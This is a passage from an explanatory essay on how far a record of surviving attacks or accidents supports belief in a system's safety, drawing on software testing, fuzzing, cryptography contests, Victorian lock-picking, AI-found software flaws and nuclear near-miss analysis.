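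Engineers hoped to shorten the testing by finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause the most failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

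Having several teams each build a version of a program and letting the versions vote helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. With independent failures, the combined system could be extremely reliable. Some inputs are hard for every team, though, so when one team's version fails on an input, another team's version is more likely to fail on it too.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by treating reliability as a matter of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more.

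Anyone who claims more than the record supports must be relying on something other than the record. Littlewood and Strigini's method treats prior belief as if it were earlier experience, with *a* failures in *b* hours, and adds the new record to it. For the shuttle, we can count flights instead of hours. An engineer who starts with one failure in 100 flights estimates the risk at 1 in 124 after 24 safe flights, and at about 1 in 62 after the loss of Challenger. A manager who starts with one failure in 100,000 flights moves to 1 in 100,024, and even after the accident believes the risk is only about 1 in 50,000. Neither the successes nor the disaster makes much difference to a prior belief this strong, so Littlewood and Strigini insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation.

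Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their 1993 argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They accepted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but thought the reliability of the testing equipment then became a larger source of doubt. They also denied that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Some engineers had used the 1993 argument to defend certifying software without a numerical demonstration, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the difficulty of supplying the numbers was a reason to say openly how uncertain a claim was.

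### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers seldom have precise beliefs about every possible failure rate. They might say only that they are 90% confident a small program has no faults, because they have proved much of it correct. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial statement like this and fills in the missing beliefs with whatever assumptions give the most pessimistic answer.

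Suppose the program has handled 1,000 demands without failing. Let θ be the prior probability that it is fault-free, and suppose that if it does have a fault, it fails on each demand with probability *q*. The chance that it fails on the next demand is

(1 − θ) *q* (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰]

With θ = 0.9, the worst value of *q* is slightly more than 1 in 1,000. A more frequent fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a less frequent one would be less likely to cause a failure next time. At this worst value, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 25,000, compared with about 1 in 1,000 under Laplace's rule.

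The difference is much larger over a long period. A clean record can't lower the probability that the program is fault-free, so the program has at least a 90% chance of surviving the next million demands. Under Laplace's rule, this chance is about 0.1%.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from the assumed 90% chance of perfection, which the 1,000 clean demands could not have established. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to say whether assuming 90% is cautious or reckless. The method is also much better suited to a small, carefully verified program than to an office network, which hardly anyone would claim has a serious chance of being perfect.

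### Estimating the bugs that testers have missed

The pattern of faults found in testing is evidence about the faults still hidden. Feynman used it to make a rough estimate for the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of the problems came in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

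In fuzzing, a program automatically generates large numbers of inputs and checks for crashes or other faults. Böhme visited a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company told him that individual researchers decided mostly from experience. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) proposes a more systematic method.

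His method comes from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a forest and keeps finding species that turn up only once can infer that many species remain unseen. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. If *f*₁ kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once in *n* inputs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new kind is

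*f*₁ / *n*

Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and found twelve different bugs, five of them exactly once and two of them exactly twice. The chance that the next input reveals a new bug is about 5 in a million. A related formula estimates the number of unseen bugs as *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of bugs seen once and twice. Here it gives about six. Böhme's extrapolation formula predicts that another million inputs would find three or four of these and reduce the chance of a new discovery to about 2 in a million. The certifier can use these estimates to decide whether the extra testing is worthwhile.

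If the fuzzer has found no bugs, testers can count other behaviour, such as which branches of the program each input exercises. Triggering a bug would be new behaviour, so the chance of new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a new bug. For independent random inputs, the rule of three gives a tighter limit once more than three branches have appeared exactly once. Böhme's estimate is more useful for judging how much of the program the fuzzer has yet to explore.

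Some computer scientists doubt that anyone can extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. An engineer can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load, but changing one character of input can make a program follow an entirely different path. Böhme replies that the ecological formulas do not require smoothness. He accepts that someone could easily invent a program with a branch too rare to detect, but says typical programs are not like this.

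The estimate covers only faults that the fuzzer can trigger and detect. A fuzzer for phone apps that cannot simulate a low battery will never find a bug that depends on one, and a tool that checks only for crashes may trigger a security hole without detecting it. Böhme's related paper *STADS* (2018) explains that the formulas also assume that the chance of producing each kind of behaviour stays roughly the same throughout the campaign. Many modern fuzzers deliberately break this assumption by using what they have found to choose the next input. Böhme suggests correcting for this by comparing the predictions with what the fuzzer later finds.

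A human attacker can choose inputs very unlike the random ones used in testing. Böhme limits his estimate to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. Suppose a program examines a file closely only if it begins with a particular four-byte marker, and a bug lies just beyond that check. About one random file in 4.3 billion has the right marker, so a test of a billion random files would miss the bug 79% of the time. The rule of three would then correctly put the chance that a random file triggers the bug below 3 in a billion. But an attacker who has read the file format's documentation can put the right marker in the first file she sends.

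## Whether the attackers were able and motivated to succeed

The rule of three gives every survived attack equal weight. But human attackers differ in skill, and they decide whether to try, how long to keep going, and whether to tell anyone if they succeed.

### Contests that nobody wins

In 1998, Schneier argued against cracking contests, partly because of their rules. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the secret key, and they count even a theoretical weakness as a valid result. Many contest sponsors instead keep the algorithm secret, publish one encrypted message and pay only for the decrypted text. Most cryptographers lack the skill or patience to reconstruct a secret design, so its flaws can go unnoticed for years. Schneier lists six designs, including the DVD cipher, that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked,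 although some had been in commercial use for many years.

In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover its contents. Nobody won. Cryptographers have since broken FEAL in several ways, and according to Schneier everyone agrees that it was badly flawed. Skilled people may have put a lot of work into the contest, or none at all. Anyone who did try had only the encrypted file, whereas cryptographers usually assume that an attacker also has some of the matching plain text.

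Schneier's second complaint is that nobody controls the effort that goes into a contest. If ten people each spend 100 hours on it, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same things. They may also be incompetent.

Schneier's third complaint was that the prizes were too small. He put the cost of a competent cryptanalyst at $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks' work. If she thought she had a one-in-ten chance of finding the first break and getting paid for it, the prize was worth one day of her time. He thought a prize became interesting at around $1 million, which most companies could not afford.

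A reply to his essay, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, added a fourth objection. Some people who can break a product will not report the flaw, because they can earn far more by waiting until the product ships and then exploiting it.

Schneier (2001) went further in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, calling such contests meaningless. A music-industry group had offered $10,000 to anyone who could strip its copy protection from sample songs. It entered six technologies but withdrew one early. Researchers from Princeton, Rice and Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory claimed to have broken four, while the group admitted to two. Schneier asked whether anyone had reason to trust the rest. "Meaningless" seems too strong, since the contest exposed at least two bad schemes and attracted skilled people. Their participation was no evidence that a scheme they left alone was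 secure, but it would have been some evidence if they had attacked that scheme just as hard and failed.

### A challenge designed to produce evidence

Lie and Satyanarayanan, in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, accepted most of these criticisms in 2007 but blamed the way companies ran contests. They proposed that an independent organisation should run them instead:

1. The vendor specifies what an attacker must achieve and under what constraints, how long the challenge will last, and how large the reward will be.
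2. The organisation's own experts audit the product, and stop the process if they find a flaw.
3. If they find none, the organisation opens the challenge to the public.
4. If nobody succeeds in time, it issues a certificate that states the scenario, the duration and the reward, and that expires after a few years.

The vendor pays a fee smaller than the reward, and the organisation covers its losses as an insurer does. The organisation therefore has a financial reason to audit carefully.

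We can compare such a challenge with an ordinary contest by asking how likely a fragile product is to come through with no reported break. Let *a* be the probability that at least one able person makes a serious attempt, *s* the probability that this attempt breaks a fragile product, and *r* the probability that the person reports the break. If a robust product always survives, then

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − *a* × *s* × *r*)

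If *a* is 0.3, *s* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5 in an ordinary contest, the ratio is 1.14, which would raise belief in the product from 50% to 53%. If the independent challenge raises *a* and *r* to 0.9 each and leaves *s* unchanged, the ratio is 2.8 and belief rises from 50% to 74%. These figures are invented, but they show how much a sponsor can gain by persuading able people to try and to report what they find, even without finding better attackers.

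Lie and Satyanarayanan argue that competition will make people report a break, since anyone who waits may lose the reward to someone else. This depends on how much the break is worth if kept secret. If the reward is $100,000 and a criminal could make $1 million from the break after the product ships, waiting pays better on average unless the chance that someone else reports first is above 90%. They do say a challenge for a system guarding very valuable assets needs a large reward to be credible.

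They leave other problems open. A vendor could plant a hidden flaw, tell an accomplice and split the reward. Nobody knows how reward and duration translate into security, and they doubt that a product that survives ten months is ten times as secure as one that survives one month. They would still let developers with little money offer a small reward and a long challenge, though the extra time makes up for the smaller reward only if able people spend it attacking the product.

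### Sixty years in a shop window

The firm of the London lockmaker Joseph Bramah displayed a lock in its window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to pick it. The Linda Hall Library dates the lock to 1790. An 1851 newspaper quoted in Cabinet (2006) said the British had thought locks by Bramah and his competitor Chubb "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar".

That year the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened the Bramah lock after working on it for 51 hours over 16 days. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of Victorian lock-picking competitions, records only one earlier contestant, an unidentified mechanic who failed after a week in 1817. The lock's sixty years of survival therefore included only about a week of known attempts to pick it, by someone whose skill we don't know.

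In 1824 a convicted housebreaker on a prison ship spent several weeks trying to open Chubb's lock and failed, and two more challengers failed in the 1830s. By most accounts Hobbs later opened it in less than thirty minutes, although Chubb's firm disputed for decades whether he had done it fairly. The earlier failures were evidence that the lock would stop an ordinary housebreaker, but poor evidence that it would stop someone as skilled as Hobbs.

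In 1854 Hobbs himself failed to pick a lock made by Edwin Cotterill. His failure should count for more than the mechanic's because he had already opened two famous locks, but the contest was limited to 24 hours. He had needed 51 hours to open the Bramah lock, so it would probably have passed the same test, and the result could not show that Cotterill's lock was better. Five years later Hobbs claimed to have picked one of Cotterill's locks in private. Cotterill replied that it was a poor specimen and that Hobbs could have had access to it beforehand.

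Bramah's firm complained that Hobbs had worked under conditions that "could only be afforded to an experimentalist". He had exclusive use of the lock for more than two weeks and could leave an instrument in the keyhole throughout. Several observers agreed that the lock was still safe in practice, and it may well have been safe against burglars who tried to pick it. But as one journalist pointed out, housebreakers preferred a crowbar, which worked equally well on expensive and cheap locks. The contest gave Hobbs more time and access than a burglar would have had, but it didn't test whether the lock could withstand force.

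### Eleven years of expert study

SIKE is the hardest case for Schneier's view that a system earns trust through years of expert analysis. It is a method for agreeing on a secret key, and its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers.

SIKE was based on a scheme called SIDH, which two cryptographers proposed in 2011. The earlier attacks on SIDH that Castryck and Decru (2023) list in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* were either general attacks, whose difficulty grew exponentially with the size of the key, or attacks on special cases, such as versions that reused a key. On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition to choose new standards. Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru posted an attack that broke it completely. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the attack solved a $50,000 challenge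 set by Microsoft in under five minutes on a single processor core. It broke the weakest version meant for real use in less than an hour and the strongest in about 20 hours.

SIKE must have survived far more hours of skilled work than FEAL's contest or the Bramah lock attracted, though nobody can say how many. The design was public, researchers could publish partial results, and both a cash prize and a government competition gave them reasons to look for attacks. StatNano (2022) quotes the cryptographer Peikert as saying that serious attacks usually come soon after a scheme is proposed or starts to attract attention, or build up over several years of research. There had been "essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years" against SIKE.

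If that is the usual pattern, confidence in SIKE in June 2022 was reasonable but wrong. One failure doesn't refute Schneier's view, and testing it would require counting the schemes that experts have studied for as long and never broken. But SIKE suggests that years of study are a crude measure. The attack used a theorem by a mathematician named Kani, according to the abstract that Schneier (2022) reprinted in *SIKE Broken*. Perhaps few of the people who had examined SIKE knew that theorem well enough to see its use. If so, they spent most of those eleven years testing the scheme against other ideas.

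### Old software meets stronger searchers

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model then available only to selected organisations, found in programs that people had reviewed for years. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years, and it allowed an attacker to remotely crash any machine running it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Those runs were evidence only about inputs like the ones the tools produced, and an attacker can choose others. Anthropic says the maintainers have fixed both flaws.

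The OpenBSD search was also cheap. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. At Schneier's 1998 rate, that sum would have bought four weeks of one expert's time. If OpenBSD's long record was partly due to the price of expert attention, the record is weaker evidence of robustness now that the price has fallen.

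Anthropic was describing its own product, and some critics think it exaggerated. One blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, discusses a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD. It claims that programmers at MIT fixed the same flaw in a related copy of the code in 2007, and that the model merely retrieved the fix from its training data. If so, the discovery is less impressive as reasoning, but it makes FreeBSD's record look worse, because apparently nobody had compared the two copies for 17 years.

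The best evidence on the other side comes from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that has an estimated thirty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reported that a scan by the AI model Mythos found one vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs, and that earlier AI tools had each led to more fixes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but allowed that it might do much better on other software.

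Mythos had found serious flaws in other heavily reviewed programs, which served as a rough positive control, so its single finding in curl was evidence that curl had fewer flaws of the kind Mythos could find. Some people went further and concluded that curl must be in excellent condition, but as Stenberg (2026) pointed out in *curl up 2026 summary*, the result did not mean that no bugs were left. Five months later, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first high-severity one since 2023.

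Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by autumn the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, roughly a third of all those it has ever fixed. Some may be recent mistakes, because curl's developers make about ten changes a day, but most of the increase probably reflects more searching, as AI tools now play a part in every report the project receives. The flaws now being found do seem less serious. When a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl that autumn, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 of the others as ordinary bugs. So curl's earlier record was poor evidence that it had few flaws, though somewhat better evidence that it had few severe ones.

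Code might still grow safer with age if people remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested this on OpenBSD and found that the rate at which people reported flaws in its oldest code fell slowly over seven and a half years. A falling rate can mean that few flaws remain, or that few remain that current searchers can find. The flaw that Mythos found in 2026 was already in OpenBSD when Ozment and Schechter published their paper.

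### Attackers who hold back

A system may appear to have withstood attack only because its owner does not know that an attacker succeeded. Hobbs opened Chubb's lock in private before he did so in front of an audience, so for a time its makers did not know it had been beaten. He sold locks for an American firm and therefore had a strong reason to publicize his success. A burglar with the same ability would have kept quiet, as Allied codebreakers did while German reviewers continued to conclude that the Enigma cipher machine was secure.

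In July 2026, the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest. No one noticed any harm, but someone who discovered a serious flaw that month could still be saving it for later use. When asked whether criminals had gained an advantage, Stenberg said he didn't know yet, but that it would surprise him.

A quiet period after a break-in is evidence that the intruders have no way back in if they would probably have used one by now. Suppose the engineering firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its intruders left themselves a way back in. If they did, suppose there is a 10% chance each month that they use it. Intruders with a way back in would then have a 28% chance of staying quiet for a year, so after a quiet year the firm should lower its estimate from 50% to about 22%. But if the intruders are waiting for a particular event, such as the completion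 of a valuable new design, the quiet months before it are almost no evidence either way. The firm would do better to look for signs of continued access than to wait for damage.

### What to record about an attacker

An owner who wants to learn from a survived attack should write down five things about the attackers, preferably before deciding what the outcome means.

- **Skill.** The best guide is what else the attackers have broken, and how long it took them.
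- **Access.** An attacker who can study the system undisturbed, as Hobbs did, has an advantage that most thieves lack. One who sees only an encrypted file is at a disadvantage that a real enemy might not share.
- **Time.** This means hours of work and the number of different approaches, not the years that have passed since the system went into use.
- **Incentive.** The owner needs to consider the incentive to try and the incentive to report separately, because a valuable target increases the first and may destroy the second.
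- **Knowledge of the defence.** People who know how a defence works can design an attack against it, which matters as much for the safeguards on language models as for ciphers.

The firm can fill in part of this list for its weekend. The logs may show which machines the intruders reached and how many hours they were active. The stolen password is little evidence of their skill either way, since anyone can buy one. It is harder to establish whether they knew about the design files, but a search for the files' names, or an attempt to open the server that holds them, would strongly suggest that they did.

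## How close the attack or accident came to succeeding

Two equally skilled attackers can fail by very different margins. The engineering firm's login page might stop one of them, while the other finds the file server, starts to open it and runs out of time. The board could measure this difference by estimating how often each near miss would end in disaster if the same event happened many times. Nuclear regulators have made such estimates for more than forty years.

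### How regulators measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. A precursor is an event that did not damage a reactor's core but could have done so if other things had also gone wrong. Sattison explains in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) that in 1978 a review committee recommended analysing such events, and that the accident at Three Mile Island the next year made this work urgent.

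The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method, which in simplified form has five steps:

1. Power plants report failures and unplanned shutdowns, as the law requires, and reviewers set aside about 85% of the reports as unimportant.
2. For each remaining event that needs a full analysis, analysts take a computer model of the plant. The model lists the sequences of failures that lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability.
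3. They enter whatever went wrong as a fact. If a storm cut the power, the model treats the loss of power as certain.
4. They give equipment that worked, or that nobody needed, its usual chance of failing.
5. They calculate the probability that core damage would have followed.

The result is the conditional core damage probability. Even if a generator started on the day, the calculation includes the chance that it would fail if the same thing happened again.

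Some faults, such as a broken pump that nobody needed, are found without an emergency. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor at 1 in a million or higher. At 1 in 1,000 or higher, the NRC calls it significant and reports it to Congress.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts above 100 miles per hour hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. According to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021), the storm damaged all six lines that supplied outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators ran the safety equipment for about 25 hours. Storm debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators, but operators bypassed the strainer, and the core was not damaged.

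The analysts put the conditional probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. The most likely route, which made up about 35% of the total, required both generators and both high-pressure systems for getting water into the reactor to fail, and operators to be unable to restore power within 30 minutes. The risk was high partly because the plant had only those two generators and no neighboring reactor that could supply power.

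The table compares the storm with two older events from the programme's summary and one from Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| Event | What went wrong | Conditional probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 1985 | The plant lost its main feedwater, operators shut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve failed to close properly | 1 in 100 |
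| Catawba 2, 1996 | The plant lost outside power, and one generator could not supply its equipment for nearly two and a half hours | 1 in 500 |
| Duane Arnold, 2020 | The plant lost outside power for about a day, and debris clogged a strainer | 1 in 1,250 |
| South Texas 1, 2024 | The plant lost outside power and shut down automatically | 1 in 250,000 |

All four reactors survived, but on these figures Davis-Besse came 2,500 times closer to core damage than South Texas did.

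In a notice to other plants, the NRC (2021) called the Duane Arnold figure high but concluded that the storm had shown the plant's design was adequate to withstand high winds and flying debris. Both statements can be true, because the figure is the risk once such a storm has struck. If such a storm struck once a century, it would add only 8 in a million to the plant's yearly risk.

The figure also depends on choices in the model. Plants keep portable pumps and generators in case the permanent ones fail, and without them the probability would have been about ten times higher. The NRC analysts had little data on this equipment. One review found that portable generators failed to start 3 to 10 times as often as permanent ones, and the analysts used a factor of three. They also dropped the model's assumption of core damage if power did not return within 72 hours. The result is probably safer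 to read as "around one in a thousand" than as exactly 1 in 1,250.

### Adding near misses together

Adding up the conditional probabilities in a record gives the number of accidents that such a record would produce on average. Dividing by the operating time gives a yearly rate. In an invented example, a group of reactors runs for a combined 100 reactor-years and has three precursors, with conditional probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.0001:

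(0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.0001) / 100 = 0.000013

The precursor estimate is 1.3 in 100,000 a year. The rule of three uses only the fact that no reactor suffered core damage in those 100 years, and it puts the rate below about 3 in 100 a year, which is over 2,000 times higher. An estimate will normally be lower than an upper limit, but most of this gap comes from the plant model's information about how often pumps and generators fail, and the estimate is wrong if that information is wrong.

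The first real calculation of this kind used 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and gave a rate of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The next covered 1980 and 1981 and gave 0.16 in 1,000, about 14 times lower. Sattison warns against reading long-term trends into the programme's reports, because the selection rules and models kept changing. But these two calculations used the same methods, so the drop may well be real, though two years is a short period.

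A few events usually dominate the total. In the invented example, one precursor accounts for 77%. Hunter counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, including Duane Arnold, account for about 65% of the risk. He takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that plants are managing risk effectively. But a simple count gives a one-in-a-million event the same weight as Duane Arnold, and a moderate rise in risk would be hard to detect in a total that depends mostly on two events.

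The sum can also count the same danger twice. In a simple example, core damage requires a power cut while the only generator is broken. Power cuts come once in ten years and the generator is broken 1% of the time, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. A typical record of 100 reactor-years contains ten power cuts. Each had a 1% chance of happening while the generator was broken, which adds up to 0.1. In the same record, generators were broken for a total of one year, during which analysts would expect 0.1 power cuts, so the faults add another 0.1. Dividing the total of 0.2 by 100 reactor-years gives 0.002 a year, twice the true rate.

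In the earliest estimates, as Sattison describes them, analysts took failure probabilities from the same operating record that supplied the precursors. A single failure could therefore raise the total twice, once as an event and again by increasing the probabilities used for other events.

Precursors that nobody notices have the opposite effect, because they are left out of the sum. One of the ten precursors in Hunter's list for 2024, a generator fault, had no event report, and the programme learned of it from an inspection finding. Others are noticed but never quantified. By Sattison's yearly counts, analysts identified 162 precursors between 1988 and 1993 and set aside 223 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them.

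In 2002, people at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found cracked nozzles and damage to the top of the reactor vessel. They also found that an emergency sump might clog and that some pumps might not work properly in an accident. The NRC estimated the combined probability of core damage from these faults at 6 in 1,000, but no estimate included them until someone found them.

Double counting makes the sum too high and unnoticed precursors make it too low, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. The method is therefore more reliable for ranking events than for estimating the absolute risk owners face.

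### Asking how it could have gone worse

A precursor model can find only sequences that someone has put into it. A downward counterfactual is a more open-ended question about how a past event could have turned out worse. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, notes that actuaries treat past losses as fixed, although history is only one possible outcome of random natural processes. He proposes simulating the alternatives and looking for changes that would have led to disaster. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* adds that people pay far less attention to near misses than to losses, and that nobody keeps a database of near misses in which one hazard sets off another.

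An analyst could start with what happened at Duane Arnold and change one detail at a time. Debris might have clogged both strainers, or clogged them in the first hour. A relief valve might have stuck open after both generators failed. The NRC analysts calculated that one stuck valve would lead to core damage in four to six hours, and two in about 90 minutes, unless operators found another way to pump in water. The plant's owner can use these figures to work out how quickly staff must be able to connect a portable pump.

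The weakness of this method is that a determined analyst can imagine almost any event becoming a catastrophe. Simulation helps by assigning a probability to each version of the event. Choosing which events to examine is harder. Woo and Johnson, in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, argue that if people had considered a worse version of the coronavirus MERS in 2015, the world would have been better prepared for COVID-19. This is plausible, but MERS is an easy choice for anyone who already knows about COVID-19. A planner in 2015 would have had to consider worse versions of influenza and Ebola too.

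Organisations that rarely have accidents may have little choice but to learn from near misses. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) argue that organisations with few events to learn from can also use near-histories, meaning events that almost happened. An airline, for example, can study two aircraft that nearly collided instead of waiting for a collision. March and his co-authors do not promise that such methods lead to valid knowledge, and a near collision can be read as a sign of danger, because the aircraft came so close, or of safety, because something kept them apart.

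### Dividing the credit between barriers and luck

One way to find out what prevented a disaster is to remove each barrier in turn and recalculate how likely the disaster was. There seems to be no standard method for working out how much each factor contributed, but the Duane Arnold storm shows which ones an owner should separate.

The generators worked as designed, starting automatically and carrying the load for a day. One kept running on unstrained water after operators bypassed its strainer. This is evidence that those generators are reliable, and it changes the estimate most where there was least earlier experience. If they had previously failed once in 100 starts, two more successful starts would lower the estimated failure rate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 102. If nobody had ever run one on unstrained water, a single success would lower Laplace's estimate of the chance of failure from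 1 in 2 to 1 in 3.

The main steam valves usually close when a plant loses outside power, which cuts the reactor off from its normal means of getting rid of heat. This time they stayed open because a grid disturbance had started the generators 14 minutes before the power failed, so the generators could take over at once. As a result, only two relief valves had to open and close, once each. The early start was luck and may not happen in the next storm. The analysts left the model's chance of a relief valve sticking open at nearly 10%, partly because the valves would have been used more in a total blackout.

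The outcome was partly luck. The debris took about ten hours to threaten the cooling water, and it fully clogged only one of the two strainers. The pressure difference across the other reached 11 pounds per square inch, and the limit was 15.

The portable equipment cut the calculated risk tenfold, but nobody used it. After the storm, staff discussed moving it into position and decided not to. The wind did not damage it, which is some evidence that it would be available after another storm, but the event provided no evidence that it would have worked.

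An accidental barrier can also hide the condition of the designed one. Suppose the engineering firm's logs show that the intruders tried to open the file server on Sunday, but a technician had unplugged it to replace a disk. The server's access controls never faced the attack, so the board has learned nothing about them. If the server is unplugged one weekend in twenty, and the access controls stop four out of five such intruders, a similar attempt on another weekend would succeed with probability

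0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19

A board that counted the unplugged server as a permanent defence would put this probability at zero.

### Hindsight and the two gambler's fallacies

Sandman (2015), who advises organisations on how to talk about risk, points out in *Warning, or False Alarm* that investigators who look for earlier near misses after a serious accident almost always find some. When a tank explodes, for example, Sandman asks whether it had more near misses than the tanks that did not explode. If it had no more, those near misses were a poor warning about that tank.

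The precursor programme partly avoids this problem by applying written criteria to every report before anyone knows what will happen next. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear says in *Fukushima 10 years later* that the NRC looked closely at Duane Arnold only because a staff member dissented. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* does list a formal staff objection to an earlier evaluation. But the programme's criteria select any loss of outside power for review, so its analysts would probably have examined the storm anyway.

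Hindsight can still affect the calculation. The original model of Duane Arnold did not allow for operators bypassing a clogged strainer. After the storm, the analysts added this option and put the chance of human error at only 1 in 1,000. The new model is probably more realistic, but people who have just seen a rescue succeed may overestimate how likely it was to work.

Another objection is that people who take near misses seriously come to believe that an accident is due. Sandman thinks safety professionals are prone to this gambler's fallacy, which leads a roulette player to bet on 27 because it has not come up all night. He also describes the opposite fallacy, in which the player decides that 27 is not worth betting on. In the workplace, this is the belief that near misses will always remain near misses.

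A near miss can be a warning, but it does not make an accident overdue. If each near miss with a tank has a 1 in 50 chance of turning into an explosion, the chance for the next one is still 1 in 50 after ten harmless ones. However, if near misses rise from five to ten a year, the expected number of explosions doubles, from one every ten years to one every five.

Workers often do not know how many near misses turn into accidents, whereas roulette players know their odds. Sandman suggests that this is why workers and professionals disagree about near misses, although he had found no study that tested the idea. Professionals who believe that a behaviour often causes accidents treat each near miss as a warning, while workers with no estimate of how often it does treat each one as evidence that the danger is small. He considers both responses rational.

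The workers' inference is sound but incomplete. After 300 harmless near misses, the rule of three puts the chance that the next one causes an explosion below about 1 in 100. But the total risk also depends on how often near misses happen. If there are 300 a year and 1 in 300 causes an explosion, the tank will explode once a year on average.

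## Whether a past record of survival carries over to the future

Having survived past attacks can be a good reason to expect a system to survive the next one, because weak systems tend to fail early, leaving mostly strong ones.

Suppose half of all networks fall to 1% of attacks and half fall to 20%, and nobody can tell from outside which kind a network is. A network chosen at random has a 10.5% chance of falling to its first attack. If it survives ten, then

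chance of that record for a strong network = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

chance of that record for a weak network = 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

probability that the network is strong = 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.107) ≈ 89%

risk at the next attack = 0.89 × 1% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 3%

The estimate falls because ten attacks would have broken most weak networks, not because the network has become stronger. About 70% of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that this network is weak and survived by luck. The engineering firm has survived only one attack, which lowers the risk only from 10.5% to 9.5%.

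Statisticians who study survival call such hidden differences frailty. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard introduced the term in 1979, in a paper on human mortality. In a common version of their model, failure rates vary between individuals around an average *m*, following a gamma distribution with variance σ²*m*². After a time *t*, the average rate among those that have not failed is

*m* / (1 + σ²*mt*)

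If *m* is 10% a year and σ² is 1, the survivors' average rate drops to 5% after ten years. If σ² is 0, every system has the same rate, and the survivors' average stays at 10% however long the record grows. So when the average rate is already known, a record of survival helps predict the future only if the systems had different rates to begin with.

The calculation, like the board's reasoning about its weekend, assumes that the system has not weakened and that the next attack will resemble earlier ones. It also assumes that the analyst would have been as likely to hear about a system that failed as one that survived.

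A record of survival is still informative if there is a small chance that the system or the attacks have changed. If there is a 20% chance that such a change has made the ten survived attacks irrelevant, the risk at the next attack is about 4.5%, less than half the original 10.5%.

### The submersible Titan

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), *Titan* had already reached the wreck 13 times, at a depth of about 3,840 metres. The hull failed nearly 500 metres above that depth, where the pressure is lower, so it must have weakened.

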